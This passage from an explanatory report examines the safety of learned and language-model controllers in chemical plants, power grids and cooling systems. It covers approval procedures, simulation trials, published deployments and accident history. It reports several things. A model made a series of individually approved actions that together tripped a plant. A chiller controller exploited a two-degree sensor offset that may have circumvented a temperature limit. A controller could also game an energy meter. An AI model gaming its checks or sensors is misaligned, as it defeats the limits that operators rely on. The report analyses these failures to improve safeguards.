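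The gas travels in a loop, so a change in one part of the plant affects the others. A controller that cuts a flow to relieve pressure in the reactor may fill or drain the stripper hours later. This makes the plant a much better test of side effects than a single tank.

### Approve, reject or abstain

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether to connect a trained controller to the plant. The procedure can approve the controller, reject it or abstain. If it abstains, the plant runs on a conventional fallback such as PID or model predictive control.

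The owner first writes a deployment contract that lists the conditions the controller has to handle, the probability of each, the maximum failure rate, the accepted risk of wrong approval, and the fallback that takes over. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressful. The controller was allowed to fail in at most 5% of conditions, and the accepted risk of wrong approval was 10%.

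Each simulated run gets a score

f = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3c + 0.2t)

where v is the rate of limit violations, c measures the worst 5% of outcomes, and t is the recovery time as a share of the run. A run fails if its score is below 0.8. This is lenient for a safety test. With v = 0.1, c = 0.2 and t = 0.1, the score is 0.87, so the run passes with a violation rate of 10%.

Testing every combination of sensor noise, delay and drift would waste most of the simulations on conditions where the controller obviously succeeds or obviously fails. The procedure instead searches for the boundary between success and failure. It fits a statistical model to the runs so far, which predicts the score for untested conditions and the uncertainty of each prediction. The next run uses the conditions with the highest value of

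−|μ − 0.8| + βσ + γw

where μ is the predicted score, σ is its uncertainty and w is larger for conditions that are more common under the contract. The search therefore prefers conditions that are close to the boundary, poorly understood and likely to occur. It needed about 152 runs per controller, compared with 185 to 320 for the alternatives.

The weights make the search strongly favour common conditions. Jang and colleagues set β to 2, let γ rise from 0.5 towards 2 and cap w at 5, so after scaling, the last term can reach almost 10, while uncertainty can add at most 2. The search may therefore do very few runs under a rare condition, even if the controller does something disastrous in it.

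Because the search picks difficult conditions, its failure rate would exaggerate the risk in ordinary use. A small neural network, trained on 200 other controllers, therefore turns a summary of the search into a risk estimate between 0 and 1. The researchers calibrate this network on 500 further controllers, using fresh conditions drawn from the contract. A controller that fails in more than 5% of these conditions counts as unsafe and has a true value of 1. If the network's estimate for it was 0.97, the error is 0.03. Errors on safe controllers count as zero, because overestimating their risk only reduces performance. The correction, q, is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors, so at least 90% of the errors are no larger than q.

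The procedure approves a new controller if its estimated risk plus q is at most 0.05. It rejects the controller if the estimate alone is above 0.05, and abstains otherwise. With q = 0.03, for example, it would approve a controller with an estimate of 0.01, abstain at 0.03 and reject at 0.08.

Jang and colleagues tested the procedure on the Tennessee Eastman process and on a simulated paper machine. On average across the two, 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The procedure gave a definite answer, either approval or rejection, for 88.6% of controllers, compared with 79.8% for that alternative. When the researchers adjusted all the methods to give definite answers in 85% of cases, the gap in unsafe approvals narrowed, with 4.8% for the procedure and 7.2% for the closest alternative.

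The average also combines different rates of false approvals, 5.1% on the Tennessee Eastman process and 3.7% on the paper machine. The paper machine's "safety" limits concerned the weight and moisture of the paper, so a false approval there might spoil some paper but wouldn't hurt anyone.

Removing the option to abstain raised false approvals to 16.4%, a bigger increase than removing either the boundary search or the weighting by the contract. But a plant isn't necessarily safe when the procedure abstains. The fallback, robust model predictive control, had a false-approval rate of 11.2% in the same comparison.

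### An average over many controllers

Jang and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it is weaker than these results. Under it, the probability that a controller is both unsafe and approved is at most 10%. Suppose the procedure examines 1,000 controllers and approves 300, of which 100 are unsafe. The guarantee holds because 100 is 10% of 1,000, even though a third of the approved controllers are unsafe.

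The guarantee assumes that the new controller comes from the same source as the 500 used for calibration, which were trained with 18 combinations of settings, each repeated from about 28 random starting points. An engineer who trains 50 controllers and submits only the best-scoring one breaks this assumption. The calibration conditions must also be separate from those used in the search and in training the network, and the network must not change afterwards.

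The contract also has to describe the plant correctly. False approvals rose to 7.2% when actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% rate to 9.2%, but it requires someone to notice that conditions have changed.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee is about the procedure's average record. That gives a plant owner good reason to trust the procedure, but it doesn't show whether the one controller they install can handle a particular operating condition.

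Even a correctly approved controller can fail often. The contract allows the controller to fail in 5% of runs, and each run of the Tennessee Eastman process covers 48 hours. If the plant's conditions matched the contract, an approved controller could fail about nine times a year. Many of these failures might be harmless, given how the score works. But if all nine reached the trip, and the trip failed one time in a hundred, there would be an accident about every 11 years.

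### A general-purpose model above the control loops

Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, also used the Tennessee Eastman process for the experiment with general-purpose models described earlier. The model receives a summary of the plant when an alarm sounds, and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. The summary includes the distance to each limit and the projected time until the plant reaches it. The model then chooses one of twelve diagnoses and one action.

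The model can only change one of nine setpoints, switch on one of two protective features, start one of four prepared procedures (such as cutting production by 25%), do nothing, or shut the plant down in an orderly way. A separate program checks that the action is within fixed limits on size and frequency. If the action changes a setpoint or switches on a protective feature, the program also simulates the next six hours.

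Alhazmi compared the models with two conventional controllers. The reference controller follows a strategy that Ricker published in 1996. The baseline uses the same strategy with its two protective features switched off. One corrects the composition of the feed, and the other cuts production as the plant approaches a limit. The models could switch both features on, so much of the experiment tested whether they would do so when needed.

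The experiments used 13 scenarios. Five had a disturbance that the baseline could handle without help. Five others had a disturbance that always tripped the baseline plant but not the reference plant. The last three changed the required product grade by more than the baseline could follow. Each scenario ran with three patterns of measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs per controller. A trip or a shutdown counted as a failure.

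| Controller | Runs within limits, out of 39 | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | none |
| Reference controller | 39 | none |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort (main model) | 39 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |

None of the models had any training for this plant, so three trips in 156 runs is an impressive result. It also contradicts the view that language models are too erratic to have any authority over a process. But a much simpler program, a short table of rules that Alhazmi wrote, kept the plant within its limits as well as the main model did when given the same summary and permitted actions. Its rules included cutting production when the pressure is critical and switching on the protective features if an alarm persists.

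The main model was much better than the rule table at finding causes. It identified the fault in all 15 runs that would have tripped the baseline, whereas the rule table did so in 2. This could be valuable in a plant, because a maintenance crew needs to know the cause. The scoring was generous, however, because a run counted as correct if the right diagnosis appeared at any point, even if the model later changed it. The final diagnosis was right less often.

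The main model also kept the plant safe partly by producing less. In those 15 runs, it held one of the reactant feeds about 19% below the reference controller's level. Peak pressure averaged 2,774 kPa with the model and 2,797 kPa with the reference controller, both well below the 3,000 kPa trip point.

Across all four configurations, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that required no intervention. Only one of these interventions led to a trip. But operators in a real control room would have to follow and perhaps explain each of the others, and they would probably start to ignore them.

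Alhazmi then repeated the main model's 39 runs without the simulated forecast, and again without any checks. The plant stayed within its limits every time, so the main model's good record didn't depend on the checks. In the original runs, the forecast had never rejected a proposal, and the fixed limits had rejected only three, all at or barely over a limit. Because there were no dangerous proposals to stop, the experiment can't show how well the checks would stop one. It also kept the short list of permitted actions and didn't include GLM-5.2, the model with two trips.

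### Acceptable actions that added up to a trip

One of GLM-5.2's trips shows what the checks can miss. The composition of the feed was varying at random, the reactor's pressure was normal, and the baseline would have kept the plant running without help. The model nevertheless diagnosed several faults at once, switched on both protective features, cut production and moved several setpoints. The stripper emptied, and the plant tripped after 16.5 hours.

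Every action had passed the checks. The program simulated six hours with the proposed action and six hours without it. It rejected any action that would cause a trip when doing nothing would not, or bring a trip forward by more than six minutes.

A series of actions can each pass the check and together put the plant on course to trip. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the stripper holds 4.5 cubic metres and an action makes it lose 0.2 cubic metres an hour. The forecast for six hours later is 3.3, well above the minimum of 1, so the action passes. Three hours later the stripper holds 3.9, and another action doubles the loss. The six-hour forecast is now 1.5, so this action passes too. After three more hours the stripper holds 2.7, and the plant will trip in a little over four hours if nothing changes. From then on, the program compares each new action with a plant that is already going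 to trip, so it accepts actions that do nothing to prevent the trip.

This problem also arises in Krakovna and colleagues' puzzle about the open house door, where each comparison also started from the latest action. If the program also simulated the plant without any of the model's recent actions, the comparison would show that those actions were draining the stripper, with four hours left to reverse them. In Alhazmi's experiment, some actions would be impossible to reverse, because the model could not switch a protective feature off once it was on.

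The forecasts also left out the real disturbance, which nobody had told the program about. For pressure and temperature, the checks rejected actions that used up too much of the safety margin, but for the vessels' levels they rejected only actions predicted to cause a trip. In all three failed runs, the stripper's level tripped the plant.

The other two failures came from a wrong diagnosis. Claude Sonnet-5 at low effort mistook a change in the feed's composition for a sticking valve. At high effort, with the same scenario and noise, it found the true cause and kept the plant running. This is only one pair of runs, so it doesn't establish that more reasoning makes the model safer. In the other failure, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the fault correctly, then switched to a wrong diagnosis.

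### What 39 successes can establish

Suppose each run is an independent random draw with the same probability p of failure. The probability of 39 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁹. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/39) ≈ 0.074

so with the usual 95% confidence, a perfect score in 39 runs is compatible with a failure rate of about 7%. At that rate, a plant would trip or shut down about once in every 14 disturbances. The 15 runs that would have tripped the baseline are the more relevant ones for safety, and a perfect score there allows a failure rate of about 18%.

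Even these figures rest on doubtful assumptions. The three runs of each scenario differed only in measurement noise, so they were more like repeats than separate tests. If each set of three counts as one test, the controller succeeded in five dangerous scenarios out of five, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. Alhazmi also chose the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and adjusted their severity beforehand so that the baseline would always fail and the reference controller would always succeed.

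For this reason, the 7% failure rate can't be used to predict the rate in a real plant. That would require a sample of the abnormal situations that occur in that plant, including those that no existing controller can handle. Alhazmi's scenarios excluded these by design, along with broken sensors and actuators, so they include nothing like a stirrer that has lost its blades. The real failure rate could be much higher than 7%, or lower if the plant mostly has mild disturbances.

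The simulation also left out other difficulties of a real plant. The forecasts came from a nominal version of the same simulated plant, so apart from the disturbance they were probably more accurate than forecasts for any real plant could be. The simulated trip acted on the true pressure and levels, whereas a real trip relies on instruments that can read low. Each run lasted two days, too short for anything to wear out. Alhazmi makes no comparison with human operators and writes that no published study has measured the gap between simulation and reality for this kind of control.

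A failure in simulation is much more informative than a success. If a controller empties a simulated stripper through a series of approved actions, engineers have found a weakness in the approval rule and can look for it in any plant that uses a similar rule. A success shows only that the controller handled the conditions included in the simulation.

Jang and colleagues recommend running an approved controller in shadow mode before letting it control the plant. In this mode, the controller reads the real plant's instruments and calculates commands, but the commands have no effect on the plant. This would reveal unfamiliar data and absurd commands, but not what would happen once the controller's commands took effect, so it would probably miss a slow build-up like the one in the stripper.

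### False data on a power grid

Garcés and colleagues tested controllers in a simulated plant with a single controlled quantity, using drifting, noisy and frozen measurements. No controller combined the best resilience, the least computation and the smallest error. Controllers based on model predictive control recovered better from attacks, while those based on PID took much less time to train.

Researchers have run larger tests of this kind on simulated power grids, many of them with Grid2Op. *RL2Grid* (2025) describes it as an open-source simulator from RTE, which operates France's transmission grid. It models line failures, maintenance, and limits on line current and on how fast generators can change their output.

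In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos used Grid2Op to test a trained agent that relieves overloaded lines in a simulated power grid by changing how they connect. The grid had 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet. They falsified the agent's observations without altering the grid itself, and averaged the results over 35 runs of up to 28 simulated days.

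Random errors, such as missing or wrong readings that lasted half an hour on average, did little damage. In most cases the agent kept more than 90% of its normal reward, and the grid ran for more than 90% of its normal time before it failed. However, the agent took many more actions to get the same result. Small, calculated changes to every reading at every step also did little harm.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program to choose when and how to falsify the data. Reward and running time both fell below 30% of normal. Timing seems to have mattered a lot, because the second program changed about 53 of every 1,000 decisions the agent made, only twice as many as frequent random errors had changed, and those errors had left the grid mostly unharmed.

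A well-protected grid might do better, because this manipulator could replace a few readings with zero or an enormous number, which an ordinary plausibility check might catch. The agent is also meant to advise a human dispatcher, who could reject its worst ideas. Still, the result supports the earlier warning against relying on tests with random noise. Tests for a plant should include a program that searches for harmful combinations of readings, even if nobody expects an attack, because a real fault may eventually produce one of them.

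### Limits that hold less well under stress

In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the readings are correct but the grid has changed. Their controller decides every half hour which of 54 generators to run on a simulated grid with 118 buses. One version used ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for low operating cost. The other used the constrained method described earlier, with a violation budget of zero.

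The researchers trained both versions on British demand and weather data from 2025 and tested them on data from early 2026. They then repeated the test with less line capacity or more demand. The table gives the share of half-hour steps in which at least one line exceeded its limit.

| Conditions | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Constrained reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 6% |
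| Line capacity reduced to 85% | 49% | 16% |
| Demand 15% higher | 41% | 9% |

The constrained controller was much safer in all three tests and always kept enough generating capacity in reserve. But it still caused some overloads, even though it was trained with a budget of zero. With less line capacity, its overload rate was more than two and a half times the 6% measured under normal conditions, so an owner who had only that first figure would have had a poor idea of its behaviour under stress.

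Enforcing the limits also raised the daily cost of running the grid, from £1.58 million with the ordinary learned controller to £3.50 million with the constrained one. A conventional rule that starts the cheapest generators first and ignores the line limits cost £2.89 million. The ordinary controller saved money by breaking limits that a real grid operator has to respect, so the full difference between the two learned controllers overstates the cost of safety.

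Every method that Pan and colleagues tried overloaded some lines, even the one that kept all 54 generators running. Some overloads may therefore have been impossible to avoid with the choices available. None of the learned controllers had a safety filter, so the figures don't show what a separate check on each command could have achieved. The researchers warn that a good score on their benchmark doesn't guarantee safe operation on a real grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, similarly finds a significant gap between Grid2Op's test cases and real grids.

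### What the general-purpose model still needed

Alhazmi's results could give some encouragement to people who would rather postpone safety work. Models that had not been trained for the plant handled serious disturbances, and the cheapest did so for seven cents a run. An owner might expect such models to make most safety work on narrow controllers unnecessary in a few years.

However, the models worked inside a structure that engineers had built for ordinary control. Fast feedback loops kept the plant steady between the model's decisions, which were at least 15 minutes apart. People had chosen the permitted range of every setpoint, written the emergency procedures and designed the protective features that rescued the plant. Alhazmi describes the model as a replaceable component of this system and acknowledges that a situation nobody had prepared a feature or procedure for would be a harder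 test.

Even the wording of the summary made a large difference. When one scenario required a different grade of product, the main model took no action in any of its three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points from its target. The summary had listed the target and the measurement but not the difference between them. Once the summary included the difference, the model corrected the grade to within 0.2 points in all three runs. An engineer had to find and fix this omission, just as an engineer has to find a variable missing from a reward.

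An owner who waited for a better model would therefore still have to do most of this work later. Until then, the plant would run without protective features that have been in the literature since 1996 and can be switched on by a short table of rules. The general-purpose model mainly added diagnosis, which the owner can introduce later, at first as advice to the operator, without removing anything already in place.

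## Records from operating plants under AI control

Learned controllers have run data-centre cooling, the chillers of large buildings, a distillation column and a factory's heating network. Engineers can learn some things from running a controller on real equipment that they can't learn from a simulator, such as whether operators will tolerate it. But most public accounts come from companies that built, sold or bought these systems, and they leave out much of what a safety engineer would want to know.

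### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the staff found checking and entering the recommendations too much work, and asked whether they could get the same savings without doing it by hand. Google then let the system change the settings itself.

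Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards combinations that break a safety limit or whose effects it can't predict with confidence, then chooses the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. It sends this choice from Google's cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a second set of limits before carrying it out.

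Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Each one serves mainly one or two of the five properties defined earlier:

| Mechanism | Property |
|---|---|
| Operators can override the AI at any time | Handing over on command |
| The site's own rules stand ready as a backup | Handing over on command, robustness |
| Transfers are smooth, without sudden changes | Handing over in a manageable state |
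| Software monitors continuously for broken limits | Robustness |
| Control moves automatically to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit | Robustness |
| The cloud and the site stay in constant communication | Robustness |
| The AI drops actions it is unsure about | Robustness, safe exploration |
| Two layers of checks verify each action | Avoiding side effects that someone has written down as limits |

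None of the eight mechanisms deals directly with the controller gaming its objective. For example, if the energy meter missed one of the cooling-tower fans, the controller could improve its score by shifting work to that fan, even with all eight mechanisms working as intended.

The automatic transfer also starts only after the AI has broken a limit. That may be acceptable in a cooling plant if the limit leaves a margin. On the reactor tank, a transfer at 480 K would come too late, so the owner would have to set the limit there several degrees lower. Gamble and Gao don't explain what the neutral state is, or whether the two layers of checks use the same sensors. If the layers share sensors, one faulty sensor can cause errors in both layers.

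Google measured the energy used per unit of cooling and compared it with performance before AI control. The improvement grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, while the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to the extra data. One operator was impressed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual, which saved energy elsewhere. But a comparison with past performance can't easily separate the effect of the AI's learning from the effects of mild weather or better maintenance, and the article doesn't explain how Google corrected for these.

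The company says it deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, even though this reduced energy savings, and that it planned to widen the range as the technology matured. It did not publish how much this reduced savings, how often the AI broke a limit, or how often operators took over. The last two figures would be more informative about safety than the energy figure.

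The system's current status is unclear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it in the present tense, but the 40% cut in cooling energy it cites dates from 2016. Google reports that in 2025 its data centres used on average 1.09 times the energy of their computing equipment alone. That is very efficient, but a fleet-wide average doesn't show whether the AI controller still runs or how much it contributes.

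There is also some doubt about what kind of AI it was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source, since it might be a form of predictive control. A later paper from the same company describes its reinforcement-learning method as similar to the one used in the data centres. The distinction matters little for safety, because both kinds of controller choose actions from a model's predictions and choose badly when those predictions are wrong.

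### Alternate days in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is the best public record of a learned controller on real equipment. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested the controller on the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Trane Technologies, which supplied the buildings' conventional controls, took part in the work.

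The learned controller and Trane's rules ran the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the first two hours after each switch. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the savings might be larger in an average building. However, both trials ran in a season of changing temperatures, and the savings were smaller on hot days with high demand, when the equipment had little capacity to spare.

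At one of the sites, the controller had twelve settings, including the water temperature of each chiller, between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), the flow of condenser water, and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. It had to stay within 59 limits on the settings, which software can guarantee. It also had to keep measurements such as water temperature within 24 limits, but it could only predict those measurements. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the more their outputs differed, the further the controller had to stay from the limit.

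Chillers shouldn't start and stop more than once every two hours, but the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers therefore used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers and left the other decisions to the model. A plant owner could divide the work in the same way wherever harm, such as valve wear, builds up over a longer period than the model can predict.

The controller learned on the live buildings because the team had no accurate simulator. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day, it tried a promising setting whose effect was uncertain, after filtering out any it predicted would break a limit. Records from the old controls had proved to be poor training data. Those controls had repeated the same settings so often that the early models learned to predict from other readings alone, which made their predictions look accurate but left them useless for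 choosing a setting.

To catch this, the engineers wrote tests based on what they knew about chillers, for example that running two when demand is low takes more energy than running one. They decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by its score on these tests. They retrained the model every day, so the three-month record covers many slightly different controllers. A plant that retrains its model like this needs to repeat such tests for every version.

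Writing the limits was harder than the team expected. Building managers could recognise a violation, but they had never had to list every possible one in mathematical form. Some limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others forbade things that Trane's rules did routinely, so the team relaxed them. Luo and colleagues report that the learned controller met the limits on measurements about as often as Trane's rules did. This is an average over one of the trials, and it doesn't measure the size or duration of the worst violation. Those would be the most important figures for the reactor tank, though they hardly matter in a shopping centre.

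Trane's rules ran the buildings until an operator flipped a switch to allow AI control. The system went back to the rules if the AI broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either company could also switch the AI off, after which only Trane could switch it back on. The paper reports that the system sometimes returned control to the rules because of bad data, but not how often.

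### A thermometer that read two degrees high

Luo and colleagues report one improvement that shows how hard it can be to tell skill from gaming. The plant had a thermometer in each chiller and another in the main supply pipe, where the water had to stay at or below 45 °F. In the paper's example, one chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main one, so the AI learned to set that chiller to 47 °F to get a reading of 45 °F on the main thermometer.

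Luo and colleagues describe this as correcting for a badly calibrated sensor. They are right if the main thermometer was accurate. If the chiller's thermometer was accurate instead, the water was at 47 °F and the AI had found a way around the limit. The AI would have behaved the same way in both cases, because it was rewarded for saving energy while the main thermometer's reading stayed within bounds.

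A two-degree error in a building's chilled water temperature may make a room slightly stuffy, but a reactor has a smaller margin for error. Before accepting the savings, an engineer should find out which sensor is wrong by checking both against a third thermometer, which takes perhaps an hour.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has used a learned model to move valves since 2022. CISA's table of industrial AI uses contained no example of this. The plant belonged to JSR at the time and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Its distillation column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points.

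Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, developed the controller with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller ran part of the column continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. It had to keep the liquid at a suitable level, keep the product within specification and use as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. Conventional automation had not coped with this, so operators had been setting the valves by hand.

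Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the AI controls two valves. It sets their openings directly, with no PID loop in between, which is the riskier arrangement described at the start. It works within a band of ±5% around the target level, which the plant hopes to narrow to about 2%.

The project took 18 months, nearly all of it preparation. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the AI on it. They then checked the AI's behaviour against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. In the next stage, the AI only proposed valve positions, and operators entered them if they agreed. When the AI took control of the valves, the plant kept its existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment, so it did not depend on the AI for protection. Staff also had a plan for an AI malfunction.

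The company accounts of the trial differ in tone. According to the press release, the AI needed only monitoring and "basically, no human intervention". In the customer story, a staff member recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was using the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Neither account mentions whether anyone did stop it. The customer story also quotes staff as saying that they had "no worries at all" and that the AI's reliability is 100%.

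ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. According to Yokogawa (2023), it had by then worked for almost a year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and "no problems were observed". It used 40% less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level. The customer story describes it as still in routine use.

Yokogawa also says that the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. But according to its customer story, a new, more stable version of the model went into use in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but if they are the same one, the evidence of robustness is much weaker.

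### Newer deployments

Yokogawa has since used its algorithm in a much larger installation. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its AI agents were running at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Industry EMEA's *Aramco and Yokogawa Commission Autonomous AI Control Agents*, which repeats the company's claims, reports that the agents were trained in a simulator and now control the process directly, and that the plant uses 10 to 15% less amine and steam and 5% less power.

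Gas plants use amine to absorb carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is highly toxic. A controller that circulated too little amine could save energy but let more hydrogen sulphide through. A record of energy savings therefore also needs to include the amount of hydrogen sulphide left in the gas, measured by an instrument whose reading isn't used to calculate the AI's reward.

Phaidra (2026), which sells AI control systems, describes an agent that changes the setpoints of the units that pump coolant to AI chips in data centres. The chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. A PID controller reacts only when the coolant warms up, three to five minutes later, whereas the agent monitors the electrical power and responds in under ten seconds. In live tests against well-tuned PID controllers, the agent cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80%. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company,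 is extending the agent to the rest of its liquid-cooled equipment.

Phaidra says that data centres can then safely raise the temperature of their cooling water, which saves more energy. But the higher temperature makes the fallback less safe. Suppose a sudden load used to push the coolant 4 °C above its setpoint and now pushes it only 1 °C above. The owner raises the setpoint by 3 °C, so the peak is the same as before. If the agent then fails and the PID controller takes over, the next peak is 3 °C higher than under the old controls. Computer chips can slow down to prevent damage, but a reactor can't. If an owner raises the setpoint, the fallback controller should lower it again as soon as it takes over.

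Both companies use the word "agent" for reinforcement-learning systems built for one kind of task. There seems to be no public record of a general-purpose model controlling equipment in an operating plant. *LC-Opt* (2025) presents a simulated liquid-cooling system for testing both reinforcement learning and AI agents. Its next steps for the trained reinforcement-learning controllers are a small physical test rig and then shadow mode in a real data centre, so giving a general-purpose model control of a plant may be a long way off for this research group.

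### A heating network that did worse than its simulation

Companies have little reason to announce that they abandoned a disappointing trial, but universities have more. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial on the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network had two gas engines that produce heat and electricity, a boiler and a heat store.

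Every three minutes, the AI chose one of three options for each of the four units, which made 81 possible combinations. An engine, for example, could be off or run at either of two fixed temperatures. Once started, each engine had to run for at least three hours. Ordinary software still operated the pumps and valves. If the temperature in a buffer tank left a set range, such as 45 to 85 °C during production, the factory's rule-based controller took over until the temperature returned to that range.

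The AI had beaten the rule-based controller in 90 simulated days. In three days on the real network, it lost on most measures:

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, AI | Real network, rules | Real network, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

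The researchers had calibrated the simulator with real data, and over two days it matched the network's total electricity to within 6% and its gas to within 5%. A controller can evidently still learn the wrong behaviour from a simulator that gets the totals right. The AI also behaved oddly in both settings, never using the second engine and repeatedly switching the heat store between charging and discharging.

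The difference in cost deserves little weight because it comes from only three days, and the two controllers started from different conditions. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss because it more than tripled. Even so, Lademann and colleagues describe the operation as stable. The AI was a mediocre controller, but the limits placed on it kept it from doing much harm, as intended.

### Missing counts and rare accidents

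Companies like to publish energy savings more than any other figure, but even these are hard to compare. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what another data centre can achieve. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from deployments hasn't kept pace with the algorithms. Yokogawa, the vendor at Yokkaichi, sponsored some of the outside coverage of that plant, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

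The useful safety figures would be how often the fallback took over, why it did, and how close the plant came to a limit. Google and Yokogawa don't give these figures in their main accounts, and neither do Luo and colleagues. Companies have understandable reasons to keep near misses private, such as legal and customer concerns, but operators of the next plant to install a similar controller then have to discover the same problems themselves.

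A short period without a dangerous failure is also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to trips, the true average could still be as high as about three failures in a period of that length. The rate could therefore be as high as one dangerous failure every 12 days after the 35 days at Yokkaichi, or one every four months after a full year. To support a rate of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, HSE's limit for an ordinary control system, the AI would have to run for about 34 years without one.

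Pooling records from many plants would be faster. In principle, 34 plants could gather enough in a year if they all ran much the same controller on much the same process and reported their failures honestly. No such pool appears to exist, so for now the case for a plant's safety has to rest mainly on the interlocks and trips, whose failure rates engineers understand better.

### What takes over when the AI stops

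At Google, the two commercial buildings, Yokkaichi and Darmstadt, conventional software and people limited the AI's authority and could stop it and take over. These safeguards did not require general intelligence or a theory of how the learned controller made its decisions.

The records give much less evidence of how well these measures work in an emergency, because none of them describes a fallback taking over during a serious fault. The trials in the two buildings come closest, since control switched between the AI and Trane's rules every day for three months, apart from one pause. The researchers discarded two hours of data after each switch because the previous controller's decisions could still affect the results. The effects of a bad decision in a plant may likewise last long after someone switches the AI off, and an owner should measure how long before relying on the switch.

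Staff at Yokkaichi say that if something goes wrong, they can stop the AI and return to normal operation. Before the AI, an experienced person set these two valves by hand and corrected them often when the weather changed. ENEOS Materials wanted the AI partly because such people are retiring. After several years of automatic control, the operators on shift may never have run the column in a snowstorm, and manual control will have got worse as a fallback. The plant could have each shift control the valves by hand for a few hours a month, including in bad weather. This would use a little more steam but keep the operators in practice.

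## Accident investigations of conventional control systems

None of the published trials of learned controllers included a serious emergency, so evidence of what a control system can do in one has to come from older technology. Investigators have studied a turbine failure at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in Siberia, a reservoir overflow at Taum Sauk in Missouri, and an attack on a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Each event had several causes, but none of the control systems involved used machine learning, which suggests that a controller does not have to be intelligent to do serious harm.

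### Load control at Sayano-Shushenskaya

The Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant had ten 640 MW turbines in one hall at the foot of a dam. On the morning of 17 August 2009, the bolts on the cover of Unit 2 failed. Water threw the spinning turbine out of its pit and flooded the hall, killing 75 people.

Power Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster* uses the plant's logs to reconstruct the night before the accident. That evening, a fire cut the communication lines of the Bratsk hydroelectric plant, which was helping to match generation to demand on Siberia's grid from moment to moment. The dispatcher moved the job to Sayano-Shushenskaya. Bratsk normally handled 80% of the region's adjustments and Sayano-Shushenskaya 20%, according to JEPIC's Japanese summary of the official findings, *ロシア：サヤノ・シュシェンスコエ水力における爆発事故の調査結果を発表* (2009). Sayano-Shushenskaya's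 share therefore rose fivefold, which was more than it could manage.

At 11:14 that night, dispatchers started Unit 2, which had been in reserve, and put it straight under automatic load control. The grid's software calculated how much power the grid needed, and the plant's joint control system adjusted the turbines to supply it. At the water level that day, each turbine had two permitted ranges, 0 to 265 MW and 570 to 640 MW. The range between them was "not recommended" because the water flow pulsed there and shook the turbine. Unit 2's output varied between about 10 and 610 MW during the night, so it passed through this zone repeatedly. At 8:12 the control system lowered the output from about 600 MW into the zone, and the bolts broke a minute later.

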